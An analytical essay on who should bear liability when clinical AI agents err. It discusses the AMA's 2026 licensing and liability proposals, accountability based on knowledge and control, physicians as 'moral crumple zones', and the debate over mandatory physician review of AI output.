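The FDA's exemption affects what a doctor can check and the AI Act affects what a hospital must log, but neither determines who compensates a patient when an error goes uncaught. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen write in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (2026) that it is unclear in the United States who should set the rules for medical AI, who should validate the models and who should pay when things go wrong. The AMA proposed its own answers during 2026.

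### What the AMA wants

The AMA opposes giving AI a medical licence, a policy it announced in November under the headline *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. It says AI tools can still help doctors within that limit. In March, it had received a proposed resolution asking it to draft model laws against independent licences for AI "providers". A licence lets its holder practise without someone else's approval, and it gives the state a person to examine, discipline or bar. Without one, a system like Doctronic's needs either a physician's approval or a special arrangement like Utah's.

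*The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, which the association published in August 2026, describes what should stay with doctors. The association accepts that individual tasks will change and says it doesn't aim to preserve all of them. Physicians would remain responsible for weighing evidence and competing risks, and for making decisions that fit the patient's circumstances and goals. The framework doesn't specify whether choosing the next test is a task that software can take over or part of the judgement that has to stay with a physician, so it's unclear how much of the workup an AI agent could run.

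A second framework, released in October, dealt directly with agents. Under it, an agent must be supported by evidence and perform well over time before it takes on clinical functions. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that the AMA poses four questions about which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. The AMA intends the answers to guide decisions on liability and licensure.

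The issue brief "Liability for clinical AI" followed on 29 October. It assigns distinct responsibilities to developers, the organisations that deploy AI, and physicians. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of the system's development and deployment is outside their control, according to Vaidya's *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026). The brief also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. An indemnification clause is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses, so a hospital that signs one may have to pay for a vendor's mistake.

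In November the AMA asked for legislation. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, lists its main demands:

- The law should protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance.
- Hospitals, insurers and vendors should be responsible for harmful errors that result from a product they require physicians to use.

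### Knowledge and control

Ibrahim Habli, Tom Lawton and Zoe Porter examined the principle behind such a division in *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020). People have traditionally held someone morally accountable for a harm only if that person had some control over the decision and enough understanding of what they were doing. The paper applies both conditions to an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinician has less control because the software works out the recommendation, and less understanding because the clinician can't see how it does so. The developers don't fully meet the conditions either, because they can't foresee every recommendation a system will make after learning from data.

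Habli, Lawton and Porter conclude that nobody involved robustly meets the traditional conditions for accountability. They want assessments of accountability to include developers and safety engineers, and safety testing to continue after a hospital starts using a system.

An older AMA policy uses a similar idea to assign liability. Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice* quotes the policy's wording, under which liability should fall on whoever is "best positioned" to know the risks and to avert or mitigate the harm. Because this test compares the parties, it can identify who is liable even when all of them have poor knowledge and control. Under the policy, developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for its failures and must accept it.

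Michael Abramoff, the founder of Digital Diagnostics, says his company has practised this kind of accountability for years. It sells LumineticsCore, autonomous software that detects diabetic eye disease. Because the software's task is narrow, the cost of its errors should be easier to estimate in advance. That estimate would be much harder for a company whose agent can order any of thousands of tests.

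### Dividing the blame for a missing test

Suppose the agent drafts orders for the woman with abdominal pain and leaves out the pregnancy test. The physician signs the draft, the hospital treats her for suspected appendicitis, and a pregnancy outside the womb ruptures. The table shows how the test of knowledge and control applies to this case.

| Party | What it could have known | What it could have done |
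|---|---|---|
| Developer | How often the agent omitted necessary tests in trials | Made the software hold a CT order until her record contained a pregnancy test |
| Hospital | How often the agent did so locally, and how long doctors spent on each draft | Added that rule itself, allowed more time or restricted the agent |
| Physician | Her age and symptoms, and that the draft contained no pregnancy test | Added the test or refused to sign |

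The physician has little excuse on these facts alone, because checking for pregnancy is basic medicine and noticing the omission required no knowledge of how the model worked.

The physician's working conditions could change who is responsible for an error. If a proper review takes five minutes, 40 drafts take three hours and 20 minutes. If the hospital allots half an hour, the doctor has 45 seconds per draft. Most of the responsibility could then shift to the hospital, because it controlled the schedule and could have predicted that doctors would skim. But a doctor who knew the reviews were unsafe could still have objected.

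The division of responsibility also depends on the medical difficulty of the case and the AI's level of autonomy. Few doctors would have thought of the vitamin C test that GPT-5 missed in the patient with scurvy, so a physician's signature on that workup is weaker evidence of carelessness. At A3, where the agent sends its own orders, a physician who first reads the file after the scan had no chance to stop it. In the AMA's own example, an AI system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to verify the inputs. The developer or the hospital probably had more control over the faulty data than the physician did.

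To make these distinctions, a court would need records of what the draft displayed, how long the doctor had it open and what the developer's tests had found. The performance data the AMA demands would help with the test findings if it included steps the agent omitted. A figure for diagnostic accuracy wouldn't show how often the agent skipped a pregnancy test in women who turned out to have appendicitis.

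Many cases could also depend on the phrase "as intended." If a vendor's instructions required a physician to independently review every draft, a doctor who skimmed would not have used the product as intended and could lose the protection, even if nobody could do the reviews properly in the time available. A law that based liability on knowledge and control would require examining how the hospital actually ran the system.

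### The doctor as a crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish named the danger for such doctors in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also shaped the situation they faced.

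A physician who signs an agent's work could be in the same position. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes agents that carry out a sequence of steps while a person "nominally supervises" without approving each one. It also points out that most academic medical centres designed their governance for AI that only advises. *AI in clinical documentation* (2026), an opinion piece on KevinMD, says that the software vendor disclaims responsibility while the clinician reviews and signs the documentation.

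In an Alabama wrongful-death case, a company called HeartWise escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, Bettelheim reports. Alicia Sampson had sued HeartWise, a clinic that used its heart-screening program, and two doctors after her husband was screened there. Justia's *Alabama Supreme Court Opinion Summaries* says the clinic could run up to 31 tests, and staff entered the data into software that generated a report. The physician then used "his or her medical judgment" to plan treatment.

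That reasoning fits software that produces a report for a doctor to interpret, but it fits an agent much less well. The agent also chooses which tests to run, and a contract can assign the final decision to a doctor who lacks the time or information to make it. Courts may also be moving away from that reasoning. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. The article doesn't identify those rulings, so it is hard to tell how many involved medicine.

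The crumple-zone argument has a drawback for patients, however. If the law protects the doctor, the patient has to pursue a company, which Hilbert says is difficult because several parties may have built the system, fault is hard to prove inside an opaque model, and the damage may surface only after deployment. A named clinician is easier to hold to account. The woman can ask her doctor why nobody tested for pregnancy, complain to the licensing board, and sue over an omission that a jury would understand. Compulsory insurance would ensure that a company could pay her, but she would still have to prove that the company was liable.

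Lawmakers could let an injured patient claim compensation from the hospital, which chose the agent and holds the records, and let the hospital recover a share from the developer or the physician's insurer. The doctor would still have to explain the decision to her but would not necessarily have to pay for a fault in the software. In Utah, the law protects the clinician without making anyone else answer to the patient, so a patient who calls the prescriber named on a Doctronic renewal may reach someone who never saw the request.

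### Parsons and Rodman on owning the outcome

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School think doctors should keep this responsibility however accurate AI becomes. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and health records, but their argument is about deciding what to do next.

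They say treatment has no single "correct" answer, because someone has to choose which risks a particular patient should accept. Trials and guidelines draw on populations that many patients don't resemble, and a patient's goals may differ from what a trial measured. If the woman does have appendicitis, for example, surgeons can remove the appendix or, in some cases, try antibiotics first. Antibiotics might spare her an operation, but she might still need one later. The better choice depends partly on how she feels about surgery and whether she could return to hospital quickly.

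Parsons and Rodman write that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," and somebody has to be accountable for the deviation. They think a clinician who will be accountable for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. A clinician who expects to see the patient again also considers which choices would preserve the relationship if things went badly.

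An AI system could ask about a patient's preferences and take them into account, so tailoring treatment doesn't by itself require a human. The argument rests on the doctor's stake in the outcome, which can distort judgement as well as improve it. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a scan the patient doesn't need. Many doctors, including most who work in emergency departments, will also never see the patient again.

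Parsons and Rodman consider a clinician's ownership of a decision real only if the clinician still reasons about it and has a stake in what happens. Many review arrangements would not meet this condition. A doctor who signs 40 drafts without opening them, for example, has not reasoned about the decisions in them. The condition is also in tension with the AMA's request for legal protection. A shielded doctor would still have a conscience and a reputation, but less reason to fear the consequences of a careless review. The AMA could reduce this tension by limiting the protection to faults that a careful physician could not have found.

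### When required review does harm

Former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and others made the opposing case in a *JAMA* opinion piece in August 2026. They argue that generative AI rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, selecting tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease, and that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse. According to Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, they expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for some, and maybe many, medical workflows by 2030.

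Some of the evidence supports the critics. In the first diagnostic trial, GPT-4 alone outscored doctors who used it, and physicians' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse more often than better. Review can lower accuracy when doctors introduce more errors than they correct, and this becomes more likely as the AI improves because there are fewer errors left to correct.

Decision2Care's results show how much the effect of review depends on the cases. Suppose reviewers correct three quarters of its errors. Among the 277 cases it deferred, they would correct about 50 of 67 wrong diagnoses, so review would improve accuracy unless they also changed about 50 of the 210 right diagnoses to wrong ones. Among the 269 cases it kept, they would correct 3 of 4 wrong diagnoses, so changing 4 of the 265 right ones to wrong ones would leave patients worse off on average.

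This counts every error equally, though a reviewer who catches one ruptured pregnancy and wrongly relabels four cases of mild gallbladder disease has probably done more good than harm. It still suggests that a rule requiring physicians to review every decision could be worse than one directing them to uncertain or dangerous cases.

Compulsory review also limits how many patients AI can help. Saving about a third of the time per patient, as g-AMIE's reviewers did, would let the same physicians see about 50% more patients. That would help, but a region with a third of the doctors it needs would still leave half of its patients unseen, and those patients may get no care at all unless they can use AI without physician review.

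The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied to the *JAMA* piece by asking, "is simply performing a diagnostic test the practice of medicine?" He called medicine an art that AI can augment, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an emergency department to leave their treatment to a language model. His question leaves out part of the list from Emanuel and his colleagues, which also covers prescribing and the long-term management of disease. Patients' preferences matter, but a patient might choose differently if the AI had better results or the wait for a doctor was six hours.

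A stronger reply is that the evidence for removing review comes mostly from written cases and simulations. When AMIE interviewed real patients in Boston, physicians rated its plans less practical and less cost-effective than those of the treating clinicians. A hospital could settle the question for a particular task by randomly assigning low-risk cases to review or no review and comparing patient outcomes.

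### Whose interests are at stake

The AMA represents physicians, and its proposals would benefit them in two ways. Denying AI a licence protects physicians' exclusive right to practise medicine, and a liability shield would reduce the liability costs that come with that right. The AMA's 2023 principles sought limits on physicians' liability for AI well before its framework for agents (HIT Consultant, 2023). Under its August framework, physicians would also help decide where human oversight "remains essential", and therefore how much of their own work others have to pay for.

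The proposals can be right even if they serve physicians' interests. The principle that responsibility should follow knowledge and control supports making whoever mandates a tool responsible for its errors. It gives less support to requiring a physician in every decision, because being required to sign doesn't give the physician knowledge or control.

The other parties have interests too. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring AI, although hospitals decide where to use an agent and how many drafts each doctor reviews. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Rodman has done unrelated work for Google, although the commentary argues for limiting what AI takes over.

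Doctors also disagree among themselves. At the AMA's annual meeting in June, LaTasha Seliby Perkins, speaking for the American Academy of Family Physicians, favoured more study instead of a resolution, according to *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026). She said the academy supports AI "where physicians can verify the output". She also objected to AI renewing prescriptions for conditions such as high blood pressure and depression, arguing that these renewals are more than administrative transactions.

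Physicians may become less able to check AI's work. An AMA survey found that more than 80% of physicians now use AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023, and that 88% are concerned about losing skills (Pennic, 2026, *AMA Survey*). Emanuel and his colleagues see that loss as a reason to plan for autonomous AI, while the AMA sees it as a reason to preserve independent expertise through training. If hospitals keep relying on physicians to catch errors, they will have to pay for that training and for the time physicians spend practising without AI.
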